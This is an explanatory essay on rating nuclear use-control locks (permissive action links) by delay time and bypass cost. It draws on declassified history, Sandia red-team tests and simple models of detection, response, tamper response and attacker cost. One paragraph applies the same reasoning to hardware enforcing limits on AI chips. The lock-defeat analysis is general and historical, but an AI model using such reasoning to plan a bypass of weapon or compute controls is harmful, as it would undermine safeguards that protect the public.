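# Delay time and bypass cost as the security measure for nuclear use-control devices

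## Nuclear use-control devices and what bypassing one means

A nuclear use-control device is a lock on a nuclear weapon, meant to stop someone who has the weapon but no authority to fire it from setting off a nuclear explosion. The best-known kind is the permissive action link (PAL), a device in or on the weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, starting with weapons it kept in Europe.

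Such a lock can be judged by whether anyone without the code could get past it at all, or by how long that would take and what resources it would require. Delay time is how long the lock holds off a specified attacker with specified tools and knowledge. Bypass cost is the money, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge the attacker needs. American officials have never quite chosen between the two standards. The Department of Energy's definition of *Use Control* covers measures "precluding or delaying" an unauthorized detonation, provided that authorized use stays timely. If a lock only delays a thief, the government needs troops on the way, which it would not need if the lock precluded detonation.

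Enforcement hardware means chips or enclosures that would keep AI computing equipment within set limits even when its holder objects. Designers of this hardware face the same choice of how to measure security, because the holder has physical possession of the equipment and may be strongly motivated to bypass the hardware.

### Why the United States locked its weapons in Europe

By 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons at the bases of its NATO allies, ready for the allies' aircraft and missiles to carry in a war. The Atomic Energy Act barred it from giving them possession in peacetime, so American custodians stayed with the weapons. In November and December 1960 a group from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the committee of Congress that oversaw the nuclear program, toured the bases to see how this custody worked in practice. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons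 laboratory, was the group's scientific adviser.

At one airfield, Agnew noticed fighter-bombers with German markings carrying American nuclear bombs. The pilots had virtual control of the bombs. Agnew later recalled asking the young American soldier on guard what he would do if the pilots ran out and started to take off without permission. The soldier was unsure, and Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs (Burr, 2014, *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*). In another published version, the soldier answers that he would shoot the pilot, but Agnew gives the same advice.

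The committee returned from its trip unhappy. In September 1962, at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, told General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the Americans had held "just a token custody" at the bases. Holifield credited Agnew with suggesting an electronic device, with the master control in American hands, to protect against seizure of the weapons or a "Colonel's Revolt".

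The device Agnew had in mind came from work on preventing accidents. William Stevens (2001) gives an insider's account in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, was fitting warheads with sensors that kept them from arming until they detected the motions of a real flight. These sensors would not work in demolition charges, which never fly, so Sandia engineer Don Wilkes invented a switch that responded instead to a series of pulses from outside the weapon. Stevens calls the pulses a code, though not in the cryptographic sense. Two of Wilkes's colleagues briefed Agnew on the switch in 1960, and after the European tour Agnew saw that it could also control who could use a weapon, regardless of who held it.

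The armed services disliked the idea. Three top-secret studies examined it in 1961 and 1962, and according to Stevens, some favored no hardware on the grounds that guards were enough. The services also insisted on changing the name from "Prescribed Action Link" to "Permissive Action Link". Lemnitzer told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that a hasty program could in effect disarm American forces, because troops might be unable to unlock their weapons if an enemy destroyed a headquarters or cut its communications. Holifield partly agreed, and saw no need for locks on weapons aboard American ships.

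President Kennedy supported installing the locks. He had halted further dispersal of weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit the weapons with locks, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which Kennedy signed on June 6, committed the government to devices for all weapons in NATO commands, both American and allied. In September 1962 Holifield was still describing the $23.3 million for this work as a request, so the claim in some histories that the work was finished by then is hard to believe. In 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL, and the services took about two more years to finish installing them.

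### The attackers in view

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listed the threats in a memorandum attached to the 1962 order: a psychotic individual, American or allied troops acting without orders in a crisis or combat, and an organized group or foreign power that seized a weapon by force. The Department of Energy's later definition of *Deliberate Unauthorized Use (DUU)* counts the theft of a weapon as a harm even if nobody sets it off.

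These people differ greatly in the time, skill and equipment they could bring to defeating a lock. A disturbed soldier acts alone and probably has minutes before somebody intervenes. A unit in combat has trained crews, manuals and the proper equipment, and may believe that firing is right. A thief has to get away first, and then has until the weapon is found. An allied government could bring its own scientists and keep the weapon for months.

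Washington also could not assume that an ally would keep the same government. Holifield had just read that seven machine-gun bullets had gone through General de Gaulle's car, one passing inches from his head, and he wondered aloud who might govern France if the next attempt succeeded. A figure such as "holds for six hours" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which of these attackers it applies to.

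### Safety against accident, use control against intent

Wilkes's switch could have served either safety or use control. Safety devices guard against accidents such as a crash, a fire, a lightning strike or a handler's mistake, while use-control devices guard against a person who wants to detonate the weapon. Popular accounts often confuse the two because both keep the weapon from arming, and both can look like a switch that waits for a special signal.

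For the weapons that entered service in the late 1950s, Stevens gives the accepted safety limit as one nuclear detonation per million exposures to a severe accident, not counting reactions that add no more than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. Engineers can burn, drop and shock test units to estimate whether a design meets that limit. Stevens also defines use control as the probability that an adversary can produce a nuclear detonation once physical security has failed, but adds that nobody can meaningfully put a number on it, because everything depends on the threat. This seems right, since a competent attacker, unlike an accident such as a lightning strike, looks for the weakest part of a design.

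Use-control devices also differ from safety switches in that their codes must be secret to be of any use. The signal that operates a safety switch has to be unlike anything a fire or short circuit might produce by chance, but it does not have to be secret, and in American weapons it is usually unclassified.

Safety and use control also conflict on timing. For safety, the switch should close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target. For use control, it should close soon after a valid order arrives, so that the crew is ready. Sandia therefore kept the two functions in separate hardware and gave them to separate groups of engineers, but the conflict remained. Stevens describes a dispute over bombs on alert beneath old F-4 aircraft, which had no equipment for sending the safety signal in flight. Over Stevens's objections, the Air Force chose to stand alert with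 that safety feature out of action, though this did not affect whether a thief could have used the bombs.

### The families of device

The first locks were mechanical combination locks. Some closed off a part of the weapon, some interrupted a circuit, and others only kept people away from the controls. In 1981, nearly two decades after the 1962 order, they still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe. This figure is sometimes given as half of the whole arsenal, but it probably refers only to Europe, since most of the Navy's weapons at sea had no PALs at that time.

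The PALs proper came in lettered categories, and the public lists have no category E.

| Device | Code length | Wrong tries | Other published features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 (5 in one account) | No published limit | Later versions let two people hold half the code each |
| Category A | 4 digits (5 in some accounts) | No published limit | For missiles; the crew plugs in a portable unit |
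| Category B | 4 digits | Limit on later models | For bombs; works from the cockpit; crews can check the code, change it or relock |
| Category C | 6 digits | Limit; accounts differ on what follows | Missing from most lists |
| Category D | 6 digits | Limit | Several codes at once, including ones for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Limit; too many errors disable the weapon | Otherwise much like D; one account adds a choice of explosive yield |

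Category A was the service version of Wilkes's switch. In an early version, two custodians each knew two of the code's four digits, and the mechanism took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock after they entered the code. The crew had to do this on the ground before launch. Category B used fewer wires, which made it practical to run the controls to a cockpit. Category D let commanders unlock a chosen group of weapons with one transmission.

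Category C may be only a late model of category B. Writers also disagree about how a weapon with a category C device responds to too many wrong codes. Some say it refuses further codes, and others say it disables itself. A lockout only stops the attacker from trying more codes, but neither the attacker nor the owner can use a disabled weapon until a factory rebuilds it. Outside writers say that weapons with category D and F devices also have a tamper response, a mechanism that disables or destroys the protected function when it detects an attack. The government keeps the designs secret, so all of these descriptions are second-hand to some degree.

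A long code is no protection if people already know it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, maintained that Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and long-range missiles, had set the unlock code for the Minuteman force to eight zeros. Burr quotes Blair as saying that the missile first got locking codes in 1977. The Air Force later told a House committee that no code of eight zeros had ever been used "to enable" a Minuteman. Both statements may be true, since no Minuteman has ever been launched in war and the code may therefore never have been used to enable one.

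### Picking and bypass

There are two ways to defeat a lock without permission. Picking means finding or imitating its code or key. Bypass means going around the lock without a code or key.

Suppose a bicycle is chained to a post with a four-dial combination lock. A thief can pick the lock by turning the dials until it opens, or bypass it by cutting the chain, without ever learning the combination. A six-dial lock would have a hundred times as many combinations to try, but the same chain would be no harder to cut.

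Someone picking a lock by trying codes one by one will need, on average, about half of the 10ⁿ possible values of an *n*-digit decimal code. At an illustrative ten seconds a try, that takes about 14 hours for a four-digit code, about 58 days for six digits, and nearly 160,000 years for twelve. Limiting the number of wrong tries protects the lock even more. If it allows ten different guesses, the chance of opening it is one in a thousand for a four-digit code and one in a hundred thousand for six digits, no matter how long the attacker has.

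None of those quantities enters into the time for a bypass. Call that time *B*, and let *t* be the time per guess on a lock with no limit on tries. An attacker who can do either will take the quicker route, so the lock holds for about

T = min(10ⁿ × t / 2, B).

Suppose *B* is two days, again for illustration. Going from four digits to six raises the delay from 14 hours to two days, but going from six to twelve adds nothing, because the attacker has already stopped guessing. To raise *B*, the designer has to change something other than the code: where the device sits in the weapon, how hard it is to reach and understand, and whether the weapon disables itself when someone interferes with it.

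This is why published code lengths, the most precise facts outsiders have about PALs, help so little in rating them. A category F code has twelve digits, which makes guessing hopeless, but the length doesn't indicate how long a well-equipped laboratory would need to bypass the PAL if it had the weapon.

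## When delay is enough: detection, response and the attacker's costs

A lock that a laboratory could bypass in two days may still be good enough if soldiers will arrive within one. Engineers design the protection of nuclear plants and stores of nuclear material on this basis. In its technical guidance on protecting them, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepts that attackers can eventually defeat any barrier. The purpose of a barrier is to delay them long enough for a response to begin before they finish.

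### The race after the alarm

Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, describe physical security as a race between attackers, who have a series of tasks to complete, and guards, who have to reach them before they finish. In this Sandia method, the time an attacker spends on a barrier counts as delay only if someone has already detected the attack. Until then, no guards have set out, and the attacker can in theory spend as long as they like on every step.

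Suppose an attack means getting through *n* barriers that take times t₁ to tₙ, and the alarm sounds as the attacker finishes barrier *k*. If *R* is the response time, from detecting the attack to stopping it, the defender wins when

tₖ₊₁ + … + tₙ > R.

For an illustration, take three barriers that hold for 5, 10 and 30 minutes, and guards who need 25 minutes.

| Alarm sounds | Delay remaining | Response time | Outcome |
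|---|---|---|---|
| After the first barrier | 40 minutes | 25 minutes | Defender wins with 15 minutes to spare |
| After the second barrier | 30 minutes | 25 minutes | Defender wins with 5 minutes to spare |
| After the third barrier | None | 25 minutes | Attacker wins |

The attack takes 45 minutes in every row, so who wins depends on whether the alarm sounds before minute 20. Sandia's engineers call the last detection opportunity that still leaves enough time the critical detection point, and here it is the end of the second barrier. If the only sensor is at the end of the third barrier, moving it to the end of the first gives the guards 40 more minutes without strengthening any barrier. Increasing the first barrier's delay from 5 minutes to 50 would then gain them nothing, because they would still have 40 minutes from the alarm.

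*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of Sandia training slides, gives three reasons why guards arrive too late: late detection, insufficient delay and slow response. In the example, with the alarm after the first barrier, the guards would also be too late if the third barrier held for only 10 minutes or if they took 45 minutes to arrive. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), a training module on physical protection systems, still lists "delay after detection" first.

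Winn Schwartau, in *Time-based security explained* (1998), applied similar reasoning to computers. In Schwartau's version, the protection time *P* must exceed the detection time *D* plus the reaction time *R*:

P > D + R.

This is the same inequality, with time measured from the start of the attack. In the first row of the table, 45 is greater than 5 + 25.

Schwartau doubts that anyone can measure *P* for a computer network, so he sets it to zero. That leaves an exposure time, E = D + R, during which the intruder can do as they like. A jewelry store with an ordinary plate-glass window has an exposure of 121 seconds, one for the alarm to register the break and 120 for the police to come, and its owner can work out how much a thief could carry off in that time. A network with a ten-second intrusion detector and staff who take nine minutes to react has an exposure of 9 minutes and 10 seconds.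 Exposure time is a useful way to think about losses that grow by the minute, but it doesn't carry over well to a nuclear weapon, where the loss comes all at once and setting *P* to zero means conceding it.

### Imperfect sensors and uncertain times

Sensors sometimes miss intrusions, and guards sometimes dismiss real alarms. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) therefore counts an intrusion as detected only if the sensor works, the signal reaches the alarm station, and someone assesses it, so an alarm that the officer on duty ignores does not count as detection.

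Mary Lynn Garcia's *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2001), a textbook of the field, sets out a pencil-and-paper method for allowing for this. As Rivera and colleagues explain it, the analyst starts at the end of the attack and adds up the task times backwards until the total just exceeds the response time. That marks the critical detection point, and only the chances of detection up to there count. If those chances are p₁ to pₖ, and they are independent, the probability that the guards interrupt the attack is

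P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ).

The analyst then multiplies this by the probability that the guards win the fight once they arrive.

In the three-barrier example, only detection at the first two barriers counts. Suppose the guards have an 80% chance of noticing the attacker at the first and a 50% chance at the second. They then have a 90% chance of interrupting the attack, and even a perfect sensor at the end of the third barrier would not improve on that. Now suppose the attacker switches to quieter tools, which take twice as long on the first two barriers but cut the chances of detection to 30% and 20%. The attack now lasts 60 minutes instead of 45, yet the probability of interruption falls to 44%. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the attacker's best plan may be to use stealth up to the critical detection point and speed after it.

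The delay times are less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Rivera and colleagues report that budgets and schedules often limit tests to six or fewer repetitions, and that many tests have only one, two or three. One way to get a range from so few repetitions is to take the average time, subtract half of it to represent a very capable attacker, and add half to represent a less capable one. In the example, subtracting half leaves the guards 20 minutes after the first barrier instead of 40, and they lose. The outcome therefore depends on the analyst's convention as well as on the barriers and the guards.

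Choosing a cautiously short time for every step also makes the total unrealistically short, because it assumes that the attacker does everything unusually quickly. The error is greatest for the longest and most complicated attacks. An analyst can even get a shorter total for the same attack by dividing it into smaller steps.

Harold Bennett's *EASI* (1977) introduced a Sandia method that allows for uncertain times and was simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. Rivera and colleagues go further and estimate a probability distribution for the time to get through. An analyst can then say, for example, that 85% of attempts would take longer than 20 minutes. That seems much better than a single figure, but its accuracy still depends on the tests behind it. Rivera and colleagues found no standard protocol for those tests and little record of how skilled the testers were.

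### What the attacker pays

Bypass cost can stop an attack even if no guard comes, because the attacker may run out of money or decide that the target isn't worth it. The IAEA includes this kind of discouragement under deterrence, but warns that a lack of attacks does not prove that anything deterred them. Garcia is more skeptical. Purvis (2013), in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, summarizes her view that deterrence has little value in securing an asset. She is probably right about a government that badly wants a nuclear weapon. To deter it, bypass would have to cost more than it could afford, or more than getting a weapon some other way.

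The price also depends on how many devices the attacker wants to defeat. Developing the attack costs a fixed sum *F*, which covers studying the design, getting equipment, hiring specialists and ruining some samples. Applying it costs a further sum *c* for each device. For *N* devices the attacker pays F + Nc in total, so the cost per device is

F/N + c.

Imaginary lock X has an *F* of $2 million and a *c* of $100, while imaginary lock Y has an *F* of $20,000 and a *c* of $5,000.

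| Devices attacked | Cost per device, lock X | Cost per device, lock Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000,100 | $25,000 |
| 100 | $20,100 | $5,200 |
| 10,000 | $300 | $5,002 |

Defeating lock X costs about 80 times as much as defeating lock Y if the attacker wants only one device, but less than a tenth as much at 10,000 devices. The costs are equal at around 400 devices, so which lock is stronger depends on how many devices the attacker wants to defeat.

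Lock X is open to a class break, an attack that, once worked out on one device, works on every device of the same design with little extra effort. Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, contrasts mechanical door locks with the electronic ones in hotels. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and the work has to be repeated for each lock. With an electronic lock, one person may find a design flaw that opens every door, and can then give unskilled people software that exploits it. Schneier compares mechanical locks to burglaries, which affect a few houses a year, and electronic locks to floods, which affect either everyone in town or no one.

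An attack is easy to pass on, so only the first attacker has to incur all of *F*. If they publish or sell the method, later attackers incur a small fraction of *F*, though each still incurs *c*. A high *F* therefore protects a design only until someone succeeds and shares the method.

Designers can try to raise *c* by giving each device its own secret. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, compares bank cards with pay-television cards, which often shared one secret key, so that someone who broke a single card could make many counterfeits. Someone who breaks a bank card can steal only from that account. Separate secrets don't help much, though, if extracting the second one takes only a few minutes.

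Equipment is a less reliable obstacle than it used to be. In 1991, IBM engineers divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organizations, but Anderson notes that clever outsiders now rent the equipment that once set funded organizations apart. One of the most useful machines rents for about a hundred dollars an hour. Skilled reverse engineers are now the scarce resource, so a designer who expects *F* to stay high is relying mostly on there being few of them.

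A thief with one stolen bomb has to bear all of *F* for that bomb, while the holder of thousands of AI chips would care mainly about *c*.

### Person-hours and elapsed hours

Guards race against elapsed time, but an attacker's wage bill depends on person-hours. The two come apart when attackers can share out the work. Suppose an attack needs *W* person-hours, and a fraction *s* of the work consists of steps that have to follow one another. With *m* equally skilled people, the elapsed time is about

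sW + (1 − s)W/m.

An attack that requires 1,000 person-hours of work, a tenth of it strictly sequential, takes one person 1,000 hours, ten people 190 hours and a hundred people 109 hours. No team can finish in less than 100 hours. Working around the clock, one person would need about six weeks and a hundred people less than five days. The total wages are about the same in each case, or a bit higher for the large team because its members have to coordinate.

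The Sandia methods are weak at modeling attackers who divide the work. The pencil-and-paper version assumes one attacker, or one group that stays together along a single path, and Rivera and colleagues list coordinated teams working in parallel among the unsolved problems. A delay time measured with a team of two may therefore greatly overestimate how long the device would delay fifty specialists, or it may be about right if only two people can work on the device at once.

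Applying a finished attack to many devices is the easiest part of the work to divide among people. If one person takes 10 hours per device, a hundred devices take 1,000 person-hours, but a hundred trained people can finish them all in 10 hours. Developing the attack is harder to divide because one finding often depends on the last, although a team with several sample devices can test different ideas at the same time.

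### The rebuilding ceiling

A lock does not need to be harder to defeat than the attacker's next best way to the same end. For a stolen nuclear weapon, one alternative is to take out the nuclear material and build a new device with it. If a bypass would take time *B* and rebuilding would take time *A*, an attacker who can do either faces a delay of

min(B, A).

As with code length, strengthening the lock stops helping once the attacker would switch to another route. Suppose a government's scientists could make a crude bomb from the stolen material in six months. Against that government, a lock that holds for five years is no better than one that holds for six months. Similarly, raising the cost of bypassing the lock adds no protection once rebuilding is cheaper. To get more protection, the owner would have to make the material harder to steal or use.

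This is a special case of what the IAEA calls balanced protection, in which attackers meet comparably effective measures whichever approach they take. The agency also advises against spending resources on unnecessary protection.

The ceiling depends on the attacker. A disturbed soldier with ten minutes alone beside a weapon can't rebuild anything, so he or she in effect has no ceiling, and any extra minute of delay may give somebody time to intervene. A country with its own bomb designers has a low ceiling, possibly below what the existing locks already provide.

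It also matters whether the substitute would serve the same purpose. A rebuilt weapon might be less powerful, less reliable or too big for the missile that carried the original. An ally that seizes American bombs because it expects a war tomorrow has no use for a crude device in six months. Strengthening the lock can therefore remain useful against that ally well past the point where it would stop helping against a patient thief.

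### Tamper response

A tamper response puts detection and response inside the device. Because it needs no guards, it still works after a thief has driven away with the weapon.

The inequality between delay and response still applies, on a much smaller scale. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), another chapter of the same book, gives the example of the "football", the command device that an aide carries behind the President. It is thick so that its alarm circuit has time to erase the codes before an attack can disable the protection.

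For the attacker, the measure changes. Getting through quickly is not much use if the attempt sets off the response, so what counts is the probability *p* of getting through without triggering it. For a thief who has one weapon and cannot repair it, *p* is nearly the whole measure. Someone with *k* weapons gets at least one working weapon with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If *p* is 5%, the probability of at least one success is 5% with one weapon, about 40% with ten and about 64% with twenty. Those figures treat each attempt as independent. In practice the attacker would learn from failures, so the chances with ten or twenty weapons are probably higher.

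Sacrificing weapons in this way is plausible. Anderson describes the working assumption that a renegade government prepared to have a shipment of bombs stolen would give up some of the bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one usable bomb.

An attacker who can repair a disabled weapon faces a different sum. Let an attempt take time *a* and a rebuild take time *M*. If the rebuild always works, the average time to a usable weapon is

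a + (1 − p)M.

With two days for an attempt, 180 days for a rebuild and a *p* of 5%, the delay comes to 173 days. Improving the tamper response until *p* is 1% raises it only to 180 days. For a thief who cannot rebuild the weapon, the same improvement cuts the chance of success by a factor of five. Improving an already good tamper response is therefore worthwhile mainly against attackers who have no weapons factory. For those who have one, the delay depends mostly on *M*. Rebuilding a disabled weapon probably takes no longer than making a new one from its material, so a tamper response can raise the delay to about the time needed to rebuild, but no further.

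The sensitivity of a tamper response is also limited by the risk that it will go off by mistake. Anderson describes a trade-off between false alarms and missed ones in the tamper-sensing modules that banks use to protect their keys. A module that destroys itself when frozen won't reliably survive air freight, since aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, and some modules that Anderson's group bought on eBay didn't work when they arrived. A bank can buy another module, but an army could find its weapons disabled at the start of a war, which is what General Lemnitzer feared when he resisted the hasty introduction of locks.

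### Where delay fails

Delay alone fails when nobody detects the attack, when nobody can respond to it, when the attacker can keep the device in private for as long as they like, or when the attacker has copies to practice on.

Lack of detection is the worst of these for an owner who relies on guards. An insider who has secretly learned a code doesn't have to break anything, so the owner may still believe the lock is secure.

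If a weapon is stolen, response is more likely to be the problem than detection. The custodians would probably notice the loss quickly, but they would not know where the weapon was. The response time is then the time it takes to find the weapon, and nobody can put an upper limit on that in advance. A lock that holds for two weeks is long enough if the search takes three days, but not if it takes a month. If an ally seizes the weapon, the United States may know exactly which building it is in and still be unable to get it back without fighting a war.

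Private possession also makes the work easier. Attackers who have to hurry make mistakes, and Rivera and colleagues defend doubling task times for people under high stress, based on simulated emergencies at nuclear power plants. A team in its own workshop avoids that slowdown and can stop to sleep, send for a specialist or wait a month for a part. Any finite delay will eventually run out, so the owner has to rely on the attacker lacking the skill or money to finish, or on a tamper response that makes finishing pointless.

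An attacker with practice copies can incur *F* before the race begins, then use a rehearsed procedure on the real device. If rehearsal halved the times in the three-barrier example, the guards would lose even with a prompt alarm after the first barrier. Practice also weakens a tamper response, because the attacker can learn something about what triggers it from each copy that disables itself. PALs are partly protected because nobody sells them, and getting a practice copy may require stealing another weapon. Commercial electronics lack this protection because an attacker can buy more copies.

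## What declassified records say about bypassing nuclear locks

The first American nuclear weapons had no coded locks, but a thief who took only the weapon could not have produced a nuclear explosion, because the nuclear material was in a separate capsule that the crew would insert only in preparation for war. Stevens calls this control absolute in every conceivable situation except deliberate human action, and even then a rogue unit would have had to get the capsule from the civilian agent who kept it. Weapons with the nuclear material sealed inside at the factory began to enter the stockpile in 1957. Anyone who had one of these weapons also had its nuclear material, so a lock had to provide the protection that storing the capsule separately had provided.

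As far as the public record shows, no official has published how long a PAL would resist a bypass. The declassified papers contain more information about what officials thought the first locks could not do and how engineers tried to test them.

### Wiesner's four objectives

Kennedy's June 1962 order came with a May 29 memorandum from Wiesner, which is part of the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). In it, Wiesner used the threats to set four objectives, each technically harder to meet than the one before.

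| Objective | Wiesner's view of the available locks |
|---|---|
| Protect weapons from a psychotic individual | Earlier measures had partly achieved this, and the locks would add "probably decisive" protection |
| Meet the legal and political requirements of American control | Outside the scope of the review |
| Keep American and allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat | The locks would "certainly deter" this |
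| Make sure that an organized group or foreign power could not use a weapon it had seized | Not fully achievable without further development |

Wiesner wrote that to stop a foreign power from using a weapon in its possession, engineers would have to develop a way to make the weapon destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. The White House therefore knew, before it paid for most of the locks, that they could not be relied on against such a power. Kennedy was buying them mainly to protect against disturbed soldiers and disobedient units.

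Even for disobedient units, Wiesner used the weak word "deter," which suggests that a unit might be able to get past the lock but probably wouldn't try. That seems reasonable for soldiers who would have to tamper with a nuclear weapon in front of their comrades, perhaps during a battle, but less so for a commander who has already decided to disobey.

The released parts of Wiesner's memorandum give no delay times. In one White House copy, a long deletion comes just before the words "Despite the limitations of this equipment". The deleted lines probably described those limitations and may have included an estimate of how long a bypass would take.

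The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, proposed an electromechanical lock with a preset numerical code for most aircraft bombs and for the warheads of longer-range missiles. Bombs that could not easily take this lock would temporarily get a mechanical combination lock. For those bombs, and for short-range missiles and 8-inch shells, crews would keep a part needed for arming in a "self-destruct" safe. The program therefore already included some self-destruction, but it protected a part stored outside the weapon. The Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon that was probably one of the easiest to carry off, would get neither a lock nor a safe because it was so small and might be deployed far forward.

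The commission estimated the cost of five versions of the program.

| Option | Weapons covered | Expected completion | Total cost | Cost in fiscal year 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million | $7.8 million |
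| III | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million | $8.7 million |
| IV | Option III plus American forces' weapons in NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million | $10.7 million |
| V | Option IV plus the American weapons in Britain and those for carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million | $10.7 million |

Kennedy chose option V. Its cost was within $100,000 of the $23.3 million request that Holifield described to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that September. The five options covered different numbers of weapons but used the same kinds of lock. Option V cost eight times as much as option I without making the lock on any single weapon harder to bypass.

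Wiesner recommended building an electronic lock into all future weapons and starting an "aggressive" research program on stronger locks, including self-destruction. Kennedy ordered the commission to urgently study more advanced devices.

Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the codes. In an emergency, a higher headquarters could release them to the American custodian at the site, making the weapons as ready to fire as they had been without locks. This addressed the generals' fear of being disarmed. But in the kind of crisis that Wiesner's third objective covered, the delay might then last only as long as it took to get the code out of the custodian.

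### Numbers for accidents, scenarios for attackers

Accident safety had numerical goals from early on. According to Stevens, the military's written requirements for the earliest sealed weapons were between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000, looser than one in a million. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program*, an order approved on August 5, 2026, keeps the limit of one in a million for each accident and allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance that a weapon will detonate prematurely over its lifetime in normal conditions.

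For use control, the same list of design requirements has no public number, and officials work from threat scenarios instead. The two kinds of requirement have different forms. A safety requirement limits a probability:

P(detonation, given an accident) ≤ 10⁻⁶.

A use-control requirement based on delay would set a minimum time for each threat *j*:

Tⱼ ≥ τⱼ.

Here Tⱼ is how long the weapon delays attacker j, and τⱼ is the minimum delay required. That minimum would be different for a disturbed soldier with a toolbox than for a foreign laboratory.

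Engineers can't confirm a one-in-a-million chance of failure by testing alone, because reaching 95% confidence would take about three million trials without a failure. They can instead combine independent safety features. If two features each fail once in a thousand accidents, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in about one accident in a million. This reasoning doesn't hold for a human attacker, who may learn from the first feature how to defeat the second. Multiplying the two probabilities would then make the weapon look much more secure than it is.

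When Sandia took over development of advanced use control in 1963, it had no target probability or delay time to design to. Stevens writes that the work differed fundamentally from ordinary weapons engineering because there was "no performance specification against which to design, test and evaluate". Nobody had defined the threats or the right responses to them. In the notation above, engineers had no list of *j* or value for any τⱼ.

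Sandia responded by setting up a Counter-Effort division to attack the designs. The engineers called this "blackhatting" and called the designers "whitehats". Sandia also hired two outside firms, the Stanford Research Institute and Braddock, Dunn and McDonald, from July 1963 to November 1965, because it worried that its own staff had specialized too narrowly in nuclear weapons. The blackhats attacked only the protective hardware, not the way people handled the codes, so a device that survived their attacks might still be easy to defeat through a careless or corrupt custodian.

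Inside knowledge was another weakness. The National Security Archive (2022) describes a Sandia report from October 1961 in which Stevens warned that the government's manuals and training for military crews were so thorough that they might teach a would-be saboteur how the weapons worked. Stevens recommended leaving out unnecessary detail and giving the manuals to fewer people, which would have raised the bypass cost without changing the lock.

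The Archive also describes a safety review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile, which found that a knowledgeable crew member might be able to launch one without authority. The Navy proposed changes, but Richard Shay, an Atomic Energy Commission official, thought they weren't enough. Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, agreed, and the Navy eventually had to spend millions of dollars on new hardware and procedures. The weakness was in the launch system, not in a PAL, but the case shows that a scenario can lead to a firm requirement without anyone calculating a probability.

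### The two-week trial

The best-documented attack on a PAL was an attempt to pick one. Bob Stromberg, who supervised the group at Sandia in which Wilkes invented the coded switch, told Stevens that prototypes went to a facility of the National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking agency. People there spent about two weeks trying to find the code and failed. John Kane, an engineer in Stromberg's group, was not satisfied, so he ran some experiments and worked out a way to pick the code.

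Stevens reports how long the failed attempt lasted but not how long the successful one took. If Kane needed more than two weeks, the agency might have stopped too early. But Kane may have needed only an afternoon after having the idea.

A trial that ends without success shows only that the delay time was longer than the trial for that team, using the methods it tried. It says very little about other teams. Suppose *n* teams, drawn at random from some large pool of skilled attackers, all fail within two weeks. At 95% confidence, the share of the pool that could succeed in that time might still be as high as

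1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After one team fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 95%, so a single failure gives almost no information. The bound falls to 26% after ten failures, and it takes 59 to get below 5%. Real attackers also aren't a random sample, because a sensible thief would look for the person most likely to succeed.

Two weeks was also not a very demanding length of time. One early version needed between half a minute and two and a half minutes to unlock. If each wrong code took as long, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes without a break would take between three and a half and 17 days. The prototype may have worked differently, but if it was similar, two weeks was about as long as guessing the code might have taken.

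Kane, who worked in the same division as the inventor, succeeded where the outside codebreakers did not. Stevens concludes that deep knowledge of small electromechanical switches may have mattered more than independence, meaning having no stake in the design. One episode can't settle this, and Sandia's later contracts with outside firms suggest that its managers still valued independence. At the least, a test report should specify what the testers knew as well as how long they worked.

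Sandia seems to have learned from Kane. When electromechanical and electronic designs competed to become the next PAL switch, Kane attacked the electromechanical designs and Chuck Gross, an electronics specialist, attacked the electronic ones. Wilkes later became a blackhat too.

None of this gives a time for a bypass, since the codebreakers and Kane were both looking for the code.

### Delay in official language

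Official descriptions of use control often use the word "delay". *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a Defense Department manual, describes PALs as devices that "delay deliberate unauthorized human acts from achieving a nuclear detonation". The manual's broader definition of use control covers measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorized use.

The clearest evidence that officials use delay as a formal measure is in the 2026 surety order, where the U.S. Department of Energy states that a classified attachment contains specific delay times for use-control equipment. There are two levels, a "threshold" that a weapon design must meet and a more ambitious "objective" that designers must consider. So officials have since set at least some of the values that were missing in 1963. The public cannot tell whether these are minutes or months, or what kind of attacker they are based on.

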